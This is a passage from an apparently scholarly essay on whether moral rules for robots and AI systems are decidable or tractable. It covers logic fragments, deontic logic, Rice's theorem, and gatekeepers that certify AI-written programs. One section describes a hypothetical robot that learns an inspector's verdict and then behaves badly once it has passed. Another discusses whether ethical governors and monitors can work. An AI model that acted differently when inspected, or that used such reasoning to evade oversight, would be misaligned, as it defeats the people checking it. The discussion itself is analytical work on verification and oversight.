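| Do the rules clear postcards? | some postcard is a forbidden text | none | no clash, so no |

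The procedure always stops, because the rules contain finitely many nouns and an item can receive each label only once. It also distinguishes recipes, which the rules explicitly allow, from postcards, which they don't mention, whereas Ralph's "fine" in DCEC covered both. If a guest writes a diary on the back of a recipe, the procedure finds that the paper is both forbidden and not forbidden, so Rodney can ask the parents to change the rules.

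### What each construction costs

Pratt-Hartmann (2015), in *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language*, adds constructions to this fragment one at a time and measures how much harder it becomes to decide whether a set of sentences is consistent. Difficulty means how much time or memory a Turing machine needs in the worst case as the set grows. Some of the complexity classes are defined using a machine that may guess and answers "yes" if any sequence of guesses would lead it to "yes". A real computer may have to try these sequences one after another.

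| Class | What a machine needs for an input of length n |
|---|---|
| NLogSpace | working memory that grows only like the logarithm of n, with guessing |
| PTime | a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n, such as n³ |
| NPTime, or NP | the same number of steps as PTime, with guessing |
| ExpTime | a number of steps that can grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ |
| NExpTime | the same number of steps as ExpTime, with guessing |

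Each class contains all the classes above it. Every decidable fragment in the next table is "complete" for its class, which means its consistency problem is among the hardest in that class.

| What the rules may contain | Example | Deciding consistency |
|---|---|---|
| "every", "some", "no" | Every diary is a private paper. | NLogSpace |
| the same, with transitive verbs | Every guest trusts some robot. | NLogSpace |
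| the same, with verbs like "show" too | No robot shows any diary to any child. | PTime |
| "every", "some", "no" and relative clauses | Every paper that is not a recipe is a private paper. | NP |
| relative clauses and transitive verbs | Every robot that serves some guest avoids every child. | ExpTime |
| relative clauses, transitive verbs and verbs like "show" | No robot that serves some guest shows any diary to any child. | NExpTime |
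| relative clauses, transitive verbs, and pronouns that refer to the nearest possible noun | Every robot that serves some guest obeys every child who thanks it. | NExpTime |
| relative clauses, transitive verbs, and pronouns that may refer to any possible noun | Every child who annoys some guest avoids every robot that serves him ("him" being the guest). | undecidable |

Transitive verbs add no difficulty by this measure, which is surprising because arguments that use them can be much harder for people. Suppose some artist admires no beekeeper, and every beekeeper admires some artist. It follows that some artist is not a beekeeper, but most of us need a minute to see why. If the first artist is not a beekeeper, the conclusion is true. If he is one, he admires some artist, who can't be a beekeeper because the first artist admires no beekeeper. Pratt-Hartmann calls the extra difficulty for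 people "purely psychological". A contradiction in this fragment always has a proof with at most two chains of "every" sentences and a fixed number of other steps, so a machine needs very little memory to search for one.

Relative clauses take more computation, mainly because of the word "not". *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) reports that reasoning with "every", "some" and "no" can be done in polynomial time (PTime) if all the relative clauses are positive, as in "every paper that is a gift is a private paper". With negative relative clauses, the reasoning problem becomes NP-complete. If every paper that is not a recipe is private, then a given paper is either a recipe or private, and the program may have to try both possibilities. Twenty rules of this kind can produce about a million combinations.

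Adding transitive verbs lets a rule require that something new exist, such as a robot for each guest to trust. The new thing has its own combination of labels, which may require something else, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added noun. Computer scientists have proved that some ExpTime problems have no PTime method. Since this fragment is among the hardest problems in ExpTime, no program for it can be fast on every rulebook.

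Small words can have the same effect. Allowing negated nouns such as "non-guest" makes the fragment with transitive verbs ExpTime-complete, even without relative clauses. Adding the phrase "at most one" makes the simplest fragment NP-complete.

These are all worst cases, and they may never arise in a household. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, generated random sets of sentences in five fragments. A set with few sentences for its number of nouns and verbs is almost always consistent, and one with many is almost always inconsistent. The difficult sets lie in a narrow band in between. The researchers drew 140,000 sets for each fragment from this band, and Z3, a standard theorem prover, labelled every one as consistent or not, even in a fragment that is NExpTime-complete. But the sets in the harder fragments had at most eight nouns and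 eight verbs, and a real house contains many more kinds of things.

### The pronoun that removes the guarantee

The last example in the table shows where decidability ends. In "Every child who annoys some guest avoids every robot that serves him", "him" could refer to the child or to the guest. Pratt-Hartmann measures nearness by grammatical structure rather than word order, which makes the child nearer. If "him" is the child, we only have to consider two individuals at a time, first the child and a guest, then the child and a robot. If "him" is the guest, we have to consider the child, the guest and the robot together.

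Logicians have known since 1975 that first-order logic is decidable if its formulas use only two variables, but it is undecidable with three. English stays within the two-variable part if its pronouns always refer to the nearest possible noun, but not if they can also refer to other nouns.

The proof of undecidability uses free pronouns to describe an endless floor of square tiles. Some sentences state that every tile has a tile to its right and a tile above it. These sentences alone don't guarantee such a floor, because going right and then up might lead to a different tile from going up and then right. To make the two paths meet, Pratt-Hartmann adds a verb for the diagonal direction and a sentence that amounts to "every tile is diagonally below every tile that is above some tile that it has on its right". Here "it" must refer to the first tile mentioned, not to either of the two mentioned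 after it. One more sentence of this kind completes the grid.

We can describe Rodney's night patrol with a grid. Each row of tiles can stand for the lamps at one minute, with the next minute in the row above. Further sentences can make each row follow from the row below according to the patrol table. So a program that could always determine whether sentences in this fragment are consistent could solve the halting problem. Pratt-Hartmann instead uses a puzzle about colouring the tiles, which is also undecidable.

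With verbs like "show", the guarantee disappears even sooner. Pratt-Hartmann and Third proved that a fragment with these verbs, relative clauses and pronouns is undecidable even if every pronoun refers to the nearest possible noun. A family could have good reason to set a privacy rule like "No robot shows any letter to any child who annoys the guest who wrote it", which connects a robot, a letter, a child and a guest.

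These results support Bringsjord and colleagues on one point by showing how little English their argument needs. The results don't show that the rule about letters is itself hard to apply, and a program may still easily handle every rulebook a family would actually write.

### Adding "ought"

In the Rubensteins' five rules, "forbidden text" is only a noun, which is enough to list banned papers but not to reason about which duties conflict or what we ought to do after breaking a rule. Standard deontic logic adds the operator "it is obligatory that" to propositional logic. Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, and by a special axiom, whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In terms of possible situations, an act is obligatory if it happens in all the ideal alternatives to a situation, and every situation has at least one ideal alternative.

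This logic is decidable because a formula has only finitely many parts, and two situations in which the same parts are true are interchangeable when evaluating that formula. So if a formula with n parts is true in some model, it is true in one with at most 2ⁿ situations, and a program can in principle check every model up to that size.

*Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) describes a method that is faster in practice. It translates standard deontic logic into a description logic, a type of logic designed for classifying things, and gives the result to a prover that can decide it. The paper's example, taken from a 2006 paper by Bringsjord and two colleagues, is a hospital where one robot can end a patient's life support and another can delay a patient's pain medication. The strictest of four candidate ethical codes obliges both robots to refrain from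 these actions.

To test whether this code guarantees the best outcome, Furbach and colleagues suppose that the code is in force and that the best outcome is permitted not to happen. Then the best outcome is missing from some ideal situation. But under this code, life support continues and the medication arrives on time in every ideal situation, and they define that as the best outcome. The supposition is contradictory, so the code passes, the only one of the four to do so. Their prover found the contradiction in 2.6 seconds. Anyone could do this example in their head, but the same test works for codes that are far too long for that.

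Standard deontic logic does badly with duties that arise from breaking other duties, as Rodney's apology showed. A logic can fix this and remain decidable. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) studies a logic of conditional duties by the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist that avoids the resulting contradictions and allows norms to have exceptions. The paper gives a decision procedure that, when a formula is not valid, produces a small counterexample that a machine can check quickly. This puts validity in the class co-NP, where validity in ordinary propositional logic already is, so moving from "ought" to "ought, if" adds very little computational difficulty.

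Reasoning about time and agency may take far more computation. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) combines duties with time and with statements about what an agent makes happen. The logic is decidable, but the proof allows for models whose number of situations grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸. The paper calls this limit "very rough", so better methods may exist.

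None of these logics can express "every robot ought to help some guest" as a general rule about robots and guests, because that takes quantifiers. First-order logic, which has quantifiers but no "ought", is decidable if its formulas mention only properties or use only two variables. *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) proves that quantified deontic logic, which adds "ought", is undecidable even if its formulas use just two variables and a single property.

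An older idea of Saul Kripke's helps explain this. "Sings" and "sleeps" are only properties, but the statement "it is permitted for x to sing while y sleeps" works exactly like a relation between x and y. It may be true of Anna and Ben but false of Anna and Carl, and a rulebook can permit any set of pairs. With relations, we can build grids and patrols. Rybakov and Shkatov needed considerably more ingenuity to do this with one property.

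They also point out that, with two variables and one property, the logic becomes decidable again if "ought" and "may" apply only to statements about at most one unspecified individual. We could then still make rules about whether each person may sing, but not about whether one person may sing while another is silent. This is a severe restriction for a family, since most of its members' duties are to each other.

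### How the Rensselaer provers cope

DCEC has quantifiers and a set of operators, so no program can decide for every statement in it whether that statement follows from others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and suggest keeping a library of common proof patterns to speed up the search for proofs. They are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software regularly face undecidable problems and usually get their answers.

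Their experiments give some reason for optimism. Each trolley scenario takes 38 or 39 formulas to describe. Simulating it takes about 0.6 seconds if nobody acts and about a second if somebody does. Checking both scenarios against the doctrine of double effect takes roughly another second in total. In the dinner-party example, Bringsjord and colleagues report about a ten-thousandth of a second for the first-order proofs and 0.9 seconds for proofs about what Robert believes his host believes. But these problems are small, and the group itself chose them and translated them into logic.

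*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes how ShadowProver alternates between first-order reasoning and the rules for belief and duty. If ShadowProver has no proof and the rules for belief and duty produce nothing new, it stops and returns "fail".

The description assumes a first-order prover that returns a proof whenever one exists and "fail" whenever none does. Church and Turing proved that no program can do this. A real prover sometimes exhausts every possibility and can then correctly report that there is no proof. Otherwise, it must keep searching or give up, and if it gives up, "fail" means only that it found no proof before it stopped.

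The program for double effect, like Ralph, permits an act if it finds no proof that the act is forbidden. It also counts the agent as not intending a bad effect if it finds no proof that the agent does. If the prover stops too early, the act passes both tests by default, which makes the robot more permissive when a safety check should make it more cautious.

The group also leaves parts of its logic out of its programs. The 2019 algorithm covers belief, obligation and goals, but not knowledge, perception or an agent's beliefs about itself as itself, although Govindarajulu and colleagues say ethical reasoning requires such self-beliefs. They postponed proving that the algorithm is sound (it never proves anything false) and complete (it finds every proof there is), and they had no comparable system to measure it against. The double-effect program omits the condition that the agent would rather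 not have to act at all, because reasoning about what an agent would prefer if things were different is computationally hard.

### Is everyday language simpler than English?

Everyday talk might avoid these problems by staying within a simpler part of English. Mostowski and Szymanik (2012), in *Semantic bounds for everyday language*, define everyday language as the part in which "logicians communicate with bakers". They claim that it can express no more than existential second-order logic, in which every statement has the form "there are certain sets or relations such that…", followed by a first-order statement about them.

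For example, "Most villagers and most townsmen hate each other" means that one group contains most of the villagers, another contains most of the townsmen, and everyone in either group hates everyone in the other. If somebody names the two groups, we can easily check the claim by going through the pairs. Finding the groups is harder, and deciding whether such a sentence is true of a given population is NP-complete. By a theorem of Ronald Fagin's, the sentences within the proposed limit are exactly those whose truth in a finite situation is an NP question.

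Mostowski and Szymanik argue that people can use only sentences they can verify, either directly by a quick computation or indirectly by inferring them from other sentences. Someone who learns that most villagers support one football club, that most townsmen support another and that the two sets of supporters all hate each other can infer that most villagers and most townsmen hate each other, without searching for the two groups. They also argue from a test proposed by the logician Jon Barwise, by which a simple sentence is expressible in first-order logic if we can also deny it simply, as "Someone doesn't own a car" denies "Everyone owns a car". The test gives good results, and the theorem that justifies it applies only to sentences within the proposed limit.

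Mostowski and Szymanik accept that the denial of the sentence about villagers and townsmen probably lies outside the limit, so they have to allow that a sentence can belong to everyday language when its denial doesn't. But someone who understands the claim that most villagers and most townsmen hate each other surely understands its denial too. The argument from verification also works best for small, finite situations, while a rule such as "never break a promise" covers promises that nobody has made yet.

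More importantly for Rodney, the limit applies to checking whether a sentence is true in a given situation, not to working out what follows from it. Every first-order sentence lies within the limit, including all the sentences about tiles and patrols. So even if Mostowski and Szymanik are right about everyday language, entailment in it is still undecidable. Their result is more encouraging for a robot that has to check whether everyone in the room is keeping a rule than for one that has to work out what the rule implies.

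### What a robot designer can choose

A designer who wants guaranteed answers can restrict the rules to a decidable fragment of the language. A program can easily check whether a sentence belongs to a given fragment, so Rodney could reject an unsuitable rule when the parents enter it and ask them to rephrase it. The parents would then deal with the problem when they have time to think, instead of leaving Rodney to deal with it while two children wait. However, some rules will not fit in the fragment. The parents would have to replace the rule about letters and annoying children with something cruder, such as a ban on showing letters to any child, and Rodney would then refuse some harmless requests. Reasoning in a decidable fragment can also be too slow, so the designer should prefer a fragment near the top of the table.

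Alternatively, the designer can restrict the world. If Rodney has a complete list of the people and papers in the house, and the rules apply only to them, even the rule about letters is decidable, because Rodney can check every combination. But the list has to be correct, so it must be updated whenever a visitor arrives.

If the parents insist on using all of English, the designer can set a time limit and choose what Rodney does when it runs out. Rodney will sometimes do what the rules forbid if the default is to permit the act, and sometimes refuse what they allow if the default is to forbid it. A longer limit makes such mistakes rarer but cannot eliminate them. Using a time limit also makes the robot's morals depend on its hardware, since a robot with a faster processor might find a ban that Rodney misses. The best default depends on the consequences of a mistake, since refusing to read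 a storybook does little harm but reading out a diary can't be undone.

Finally, Rodney can say "I cannot tell" when the time runs out. This is the most honest choice, because Rodney never gives a wrong answer about what the rules imply. But it must give this reply to infinitely many possible questions, since otherwise someone could make the program complete by adding a finite list of answers. The reply is also useful only if Rodney has someone to ask. When the parents are out and the children want to hear the diary now, Rodney must still either read it or not, so it needs a default as well.

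## Arguments that moral verdicts and robot conduct are undecidable

Several writers have argued that no computer can always tell whether an act is right or whether a robot will behave well. Their arguments are about moral verdicts and robots' conduct, so they don't show that any moral sentence has an uncomputable meaning. If one of the Rubenstein children says "Ralph never does anything wrong", Rodney can understand the remark and draw conclusions from it, even if no program could establish that it is true. But the arguments matter when a robot has to decide whether to believe the moral talk it hears.

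### The engineer and the trolley

Englert and colleagues start from the runaway trolley dilemma. In their early variants, either no choice is right or the right one depends on something nobody could know, such as whether a switch has rusted. A later variant removes both difficulties. An engineer with a criminal past, who seems to have reformed, delivers software for controlling a railway switch, with its complete source code. If some input would make the program send a trolley onto a track where people are working, a guard ought to keep the engineer in custody. If no input would, the guard ought to release her and let her install the software. Exactly one choice is right, and the code determines which, but no robot guard can choose correctly in every such case.

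Suppose a robot guard could always tell whether a trolley switch's software is dangerous. For any program B and input y, we could write switch software that first runs B on y and then diverts the trolley towards the workers if B stops. This software is dangerous exactly when B stops on y, so the guard could solve the halting problem.

A guard might refuse to consider software that can run forever, so Englert and colleagues add a promise that the software finishes within c × n + c steps on an input of n signals, for some fixed number c. They then write software that runs B on y for only n steps. It diverts the trolley if B has stopped by then, and otherwise finishes without diverting it.

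Rodney's night patrols can serve as B. The original patrol ends on the sixth use of its table, so software built around it is harmless on inputs of up to five signals and dangerous on longer ones. Software built around the longest five-badge patrol that ends would pass every test with fewer than 47,176,870 signals. If the patrol never ends, the software is harmless on every input. Each run is short, but there are infinitely many possible inputs. If the railway could guarantee a maximum input length, a computer could in principle try every input.

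The robot can confirm that software is dangerous by trying longer and longer inputs until one diverts the trolley. But if the software is safe, the robot may search forever, leaving an innocent engineer in custody.

The moral part of this case is easy, because we know what the guard ought to do if the software is safe and what to do if it isn't. The undecidable question is whether the software is safe, which is a factual question about a program. A robot could fully understand "It would be wrong to hold her if her software is safe" and still not know whether to open the door.

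### Rules that no inspection can certify

In Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper may take as long as necessary, but must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check. The table shows what such evidence can establish about three kinds of rule.

| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
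|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe. | yes | no |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos you receive. | no | no |
| Answer every customer eventually. | no | no |

If a program opens the safe, a record of the run proves it. A program leaks the secret if its two reports contain different words or if one report stops short. Different words are easy to confirm, but a stopped report is harder to confirm because it may only be slow. With the third rule, no finite wait proves that a customer will never get an answer, and answering a thousand customers doesn't prove that the next one will get an answer.

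Duties can therefore be harder to check than prohibitions. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics includes both, since a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The Rubensteins can catch Rodney breaking a rule never to read out the diary, but they can never prove that Rodney has broken a rule to answer the children's questions eventually. Adding a deadline, such as "before bedtime", lets them check the second rule too.

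A time limit makes any of these rules checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be both right and much faster than running the program that long.

One of the example programs searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one, so the program is safe to run exactly when the conjecture is true. It passes tests of up to a million steps, but the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program.

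### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, covers many such rules at once. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives, if any, for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, there is no general method for determining from a program's code whether it has the property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length.

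*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Call the property "good". Suppose that a program that never gives any output is not good, and choose a program Q that is good. For any machine M and input w, we can write a program that first runs M on w and then runs Q. If M stops, the new program behaves like Q, so it is good. If M runs forever, the new program never gives any output, so it is not good. A test for goodness would therefore solve the halting problem. If a program that never gives any output is good, the same proof works with a Q that is not good.

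It is less clear that being moral is a property of this kind. Fox (2024) concludes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being moral, so deciding this may be possible. One reason for caution is that morality may depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. A robot that refuses to read the diary out of concern for the guest and one that refuses because of a faulty speaker might behave identically. If only the first is moral, being moral is not a property of behaviour and Rice's theorem does not apply to it, though it may still be undecidable.

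In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the Lund philosopher Jakob Stenseke considers a sceptical argument that would extend Rice's theorem from conduct to meaning. It claims that, by analogy with the theorem, there can be no decidable moral language as long as people disagree about what moral words mean. The analogy fails because Rice's theorem concerns unknown programs. It implies that no program can always tell whether another program accepts at most three sentences, but it is still trivial to decide whether a sentence is on a given list of three. Likewise, if the Rubensteins and the Müllers mean different things by "wrong", there may be two decidable languages instead of one.

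### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and may or may not return an output, but a household robot has no final output. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, model a robot as a program that repeatedly reads its sensors, computes for a limited number of steps, and responds, possibly by doing nothing. Its behaviour is the set of all the endless streams of situations and responses it could produce. In this model, a robot is ethical if every such stream is ethical.

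*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies Rice's theorem directly to interactive agents by treating an agent as a function from a task to a record of what happened. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen think they need a new proof because their robots always respond in time and may never finish.

Their proof has a robot run a Turing machine in the background. Suppose first that a robot that does nothing is ethical. We take an unethical robot and modify it to stand idle while it works through the machine's computation, a few steps in each cycle, and to begin behaving unethically if the computation ends. Rodney, for instance, could stand in the hall, silently working through a night patrol, and read out every diary in the house if the patrol ends. Suppose instead that doing nothing is unethical, because robots have duties. Then we take an ethical robot and modify it to stop work for good if the computation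 ends. Either way, the modified robot is unethical exactly when the machine halts.

The proof makes two assumptions about the property, and some ordinary rules violate them. The first is that a bad stream is still bad after a period of idleness. "Wait a week before opening a guest's forgotten mail" violates this, because waiting makes opening the mail acceptable. The second is that if doing nothing forever is wrong, it is still wrong after any period of activity. "Apologise to the guest" violates this, because a robot that has apologised may then do nothing. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that being ethical and being legal easily satisfy both assumptions, but a moral code containing such rules might not, in which case its undecidability would need a different proof.

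They also prove that no inspector can always tell whether a robot is ethical by reading its code and testing it for a finite time. They imagine a robot that learns the inspector's verdict, then behaves badly if it passes and well if it fails. The argument doesn't require the inspector to be a computer, so it applies to people too. But the robot has to find out the verdict, which a careful inspector might prevent.

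Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that there can be no "ethical governor", a device that keeps a robot from acting unethically while it operates. This seems too strong, because a governor that blocks forbidden acts just before they happen doesn't have to predict the robot's whole future. If it can detect that Rodney is about to read from the diary, it can stop Rodney every time, whatever the rest of the code does. It would help less with duties, because if a robot never acts, there is nothing to block.

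### From "no guarantee" to "no judgement"

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that the halting problem prevents machines that learn their morals from examples from being moral agents. The main example is a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It has learned commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After it locks on to the target, civilians gather there, apparently as human shields. The drone has to reconsider, but its computation might never end, in which case it will carry out its last decision and strike.

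Passamonti then imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a new decision. By the halting theorem, no such machine can work for all programs. So we can't be certain that the drone will always decide, and Passamonti concludes that an agent that can't guarantee this is not a moral agent.

The halting theorem rules out a method that can tell, for every program, whether it will halt, but we may still be able to prove that a particular drone always reaches a decision. Its designers could program it to abort the strike if it hasn't decided within five seconds. A learned program can have such a limit too, and an ordinary neural network already performs a fixed number of operations for each output. Passamonti is right that we may be unable to foresee what a learned program will decide, but that is a different problem from whether it will decide.

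Even without a limit, the conclusion wouldn't follow. The drone may still decide correctly every time, even if nobody can predict whether it will decide. Passamonti grants that some of the drone's decisions would be computable, but requires a guarantee covering every circumstance. People couldn't meet that standard because they sometimes freeze, though Passamonti asserts that a human operator "would always decide", even if only to carry on as before.

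Passamonti might answer that aborting after five seconds is the designers' decision, not the drone's. This is a reasonable point about who deserves credit, but a soldier who follows the rule "when in doubt, don't shoot" also relies on a decision made earlier, perhaps by someone else, and we don't usually think this shows a lack of moral judgement. And if an officer radios that it would be wrong to strike now, the argument gives no reason to think the drone couldn't understand the message and act on it.

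### Uncomputability as what makes things good

Baek (2018), in *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, defines the good as uncomputability, whereas Passamonti treats uncomputability as an obstacle to morality. On this view, free actions are good because no program can predict them, and a bad action treats a person as computable. Racism, for example, reduces someone to a fixed set of stereotypes. Baek infers that we can predict harms but not "deep" benefits, which people have to bring about for themselves. Baek calls benefits that someone can hand out, such as money, "shallow".

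Baek uses this to dissolve three puzzles about future people:

- **The procreation asymmetry.** Many people think we have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reason to create someone who would be happy. Baek explains this by saying that we can predict the misery but not the happiness.
- **The non-identity problem.** A policy causes radioactive pollution, but without it different people would have been born, so those who suffer from it would otherwise not have existed. Baek says the policy harms them and that their existence doesn't count as a benefit it gave them, because nobody can cause a worthwhile life.
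- **The Repugnant Conclusion.** Derek Parfit's puzzle is that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living seems to be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Baek replies that if the huge population has only shallow benefits, no number of such lives can outweigh one life with deep benefits.

The mathematics doesn't support these solutions. Baek defines a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine" and cites Rice's theorem to show that no program can recognise one. But in that theorem, "arbitrary" means that a test has to work for whichever machine we choose, and doesn't describe a kind of machine. Every Turing machine has a particular table, so on this definition either all actions are good or none are. In both cases, a program that always gives the same answer decides which actions are good.

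Another problem with the solution to the asymmetry is that we often have reasons to act for uncertain benefits. Teachers have reason to teach music even though they can't predict which pupils will come to love it.

If Baek were right, Rodney could in principle verify every true claim that an act is bad, but not every true claim that an act is good. Pérez-Acle's result about prohibitions has a similar asymmetry, but it concerns whether programs follow a stated rule, and its proof is sound.

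### Moral problems that take too long

Many moral problems are decidable but would take far too long to solve. Stenseke starts with an agent that wants the best outcome and can consult an oracle that gives the value of any plan's result. If the agent will do only one thing, it asks about each option once. If it can do several things, it has to ask about combinations, since two good acts may have a bad result together. Order can matter too, because apologising to a guest before reading out the diary is different from apologising afterwards. In the table, no plan repeats an act.

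| Possible acts | Plans with one act | Plans with any number of acts | The same, if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, the last entry would take about 210 years. Without an oracle, the agent also has to predict the outcomes. Finding the most probable explanation of what it has observed is NP-complete, and planning for an unlimited future in a world it can only partly observe is undecidable.

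Following rules is not always easier. An agent that wants to follow whichever rules would be best for everyone if everyone followed them has to solve a problem in game theory. One solution is a "correlated equilibrium", an arrangement like a traffic light, in which each person does best by following the signal provided that others do too. A computer can find one in polynomial time, but finding the one with the greatest total benefit is usually NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Stenseke suggests that it may be easier to design institutions in which good arrangements arise naturally than to have each agent compute them.

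Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This conclusion is right if a perfect machine must find the best act in every possible situation, though many of the results depend on the widely held assumption that NP-hard problems can't be solved quickly. The conclusion shows little about a robot that only has to do as well as a conscientious person.

Stenseke also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which says that moral thinking can consist only of computations that the thinker has the resources to carry out. A moral theory that demands more than this from the people it is meant to guide should demand less. The thesis could affect whether a moral sentence is true. Suppose the Rubensteins tell Rodney, "You ought to have found the best possible plan for the afternoon." If there were twenty activities to put in order, Rodney could reply that nobody could have found it in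 time. Some utilitarians would say that the best plan was still the right one, since their theory defines which acts are right without telling anyone to search for them. On that view, the Rubensteins' remark is false because it demands a search, but "That wasn't the right plan" may be true.

### Proofs, restricted designs and fallible judgement

Englert and colleagues respond to these limits by recommending that the makers of intelligent machines deliver a specification, the software, and a proof that the software meets the specification. A computer can always check such a proof, so an engineer who provides one need not stay in custody. Motherboard, a technology news site, made a similar point when it reported that the halting problem doesn't prevent us from proving that particular programs do the right thing in its coverage of the trolley case. The statement in *Ethics Integration in CS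 Theory Courses* (2026) that guarantees about such systems "can never be total" is therefore too strong if it applies to individual programs as well as to general methods.

This policy rejects some safe programs, including the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, if the conjecture is true but nobody can prove it. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of checkable rules n bits long misses some acceptable program of about the same length. These rejections are tolerable because honest engineers can write their programs with a proof in mind. The specification is a bigger problem. A proof shows only that the program does what the specification requires, and "never do anything wrong" is hard to state exactly, unlike "never send a trolley onto a closed track."

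Another approach is to build only robots whose conduct we can check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue that designers should build good behaviour into an AI system's architecture instead of testing for it afterwards, and that the system should always halt after finitely many steps. But halting isn't enough. In the second version of the trolley case, the engineer's software always halts quickly, yet no method can determine in every case whether it is safe. To make its safety checkable, designers would also have to limit its inputs or restrict the programming language they use.

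Pérez-Acle points out that a checkable list is enough for a gatekeeper if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit any other program, so the gatekeeper doesn't need to classify every program correctly. If the Rubensteins need Rodney to run only a few dozen household programs, such a list is easy to make, and leaving out some clever but unnecessary programs does little harm.

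The remaining option is to accept that robots will sometimes misjudge, which is more reasonable in ordinary life than in the trolley case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the theoretical obstacle is typical of programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, not of programs in general. The reformed engineer might be someone who would write such a program.

If robots are fallible, somebody has to answer for their mistakes. Englert and colleagues worry that a government could excuse a war crime by an autonomous weapon as a mathematically unavoidable error. The theorem doesn't support that excuse, because proving that a robot must fail in some cases doesn't prove that any particular failure was unavoidable. Englert and colleagues recommend that every autonomous robot have a registered custodian who is legally responsible for it and keep a log that nobody can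 alter.

### Whether people face the same limits

Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could always judge the engineer correctly. A guard who checks the code by following rules can do no better than a Turing machine. To do better, the guard would need the kind of power that Lucas, Penrose and Bringsjord attribute to the human mind.

Fox gives a reason to doubt that anything physical has such a power. As far as we know, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, but it can compute only what a Turing machine can. If this is right and people are physical, no person can compute anything a Turing machine can't. The argument depends on current physics, as Fox acknowledges, and someone who thinks the mind is not physical will reject it.

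A human guard would probably not try to settle the question. Englert and colleagues allow only two outcomes, in which the engineer either goes free and installs her software or stays in custody. Most of us would release her but get the software from someone else, and a robot could do the same.

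## How language models and robots handle moral talk in practice

People already ask language models whether they have behaved badly, and engineers have built robots that refuse improper commands. Both make mistakes. To find out whether uncomputability causes any of these mistakes, we need to know which step failed. A program may misrepresent what a sentence means, miss what follows from it, or misjudge whether it is true. It may also fail at grounding, the connection between words and the things and actions they are about, as when a robot has the rule about diaries but can't tell which notebook is a diary.

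### Whether a model can get meaning from text

A language model learns from text by predicting words, usually the next one. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no program can learn meaning this way. They imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. If it had to find a coconut, its skill with the word would not help, because it has never connected the word with any object.

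Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the octopus lacks only part of the meaning. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful although there is nothing to point at. We also understand "postage stamp" well enough to accept stamps that nobody has made yet, such as microscopic ones, because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, a word gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts, and reference is an optional part of that role. They think we can infer these roles from text because human concepts shaped it, much as we can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a study in which a model trained on text alone recovered much of the structure of colour space.

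That leaves the gap Parikh pointed out with Penglish, where a program can do correct sums about potatoes even if its "potato" means tomato. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a suggestion that models may close this gap by inheriting reference from the community whose writing they were trained on. We can refer to the mathematician Peano in this way, without having met him, because we belong to a community that has long used his name. Researchers are divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that it could.

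The objection about reference is weaker for "wrong" than for "coconut", because there is no physical object that the octopus would need to connect with the word. The octopus is more likely to lack a link between the word and action. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues, in line with strong inferentialism, that meaning needs links to perception and action. An octopus that could discuss wrongness but never refuse, object or apologise would be missing half of what Warren called the meaning of "wrong". A language model is better off than that octopus because it can do all three in words.

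### Brandom's theory applied to language models

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that Brandom's inferentialism describes language models better than truth-conditional semantics does. A model trained only on text has no access to the facts that would make its sentences true. If someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout the training text, the model would probably produce sentences describing apples as rainbow-colored.

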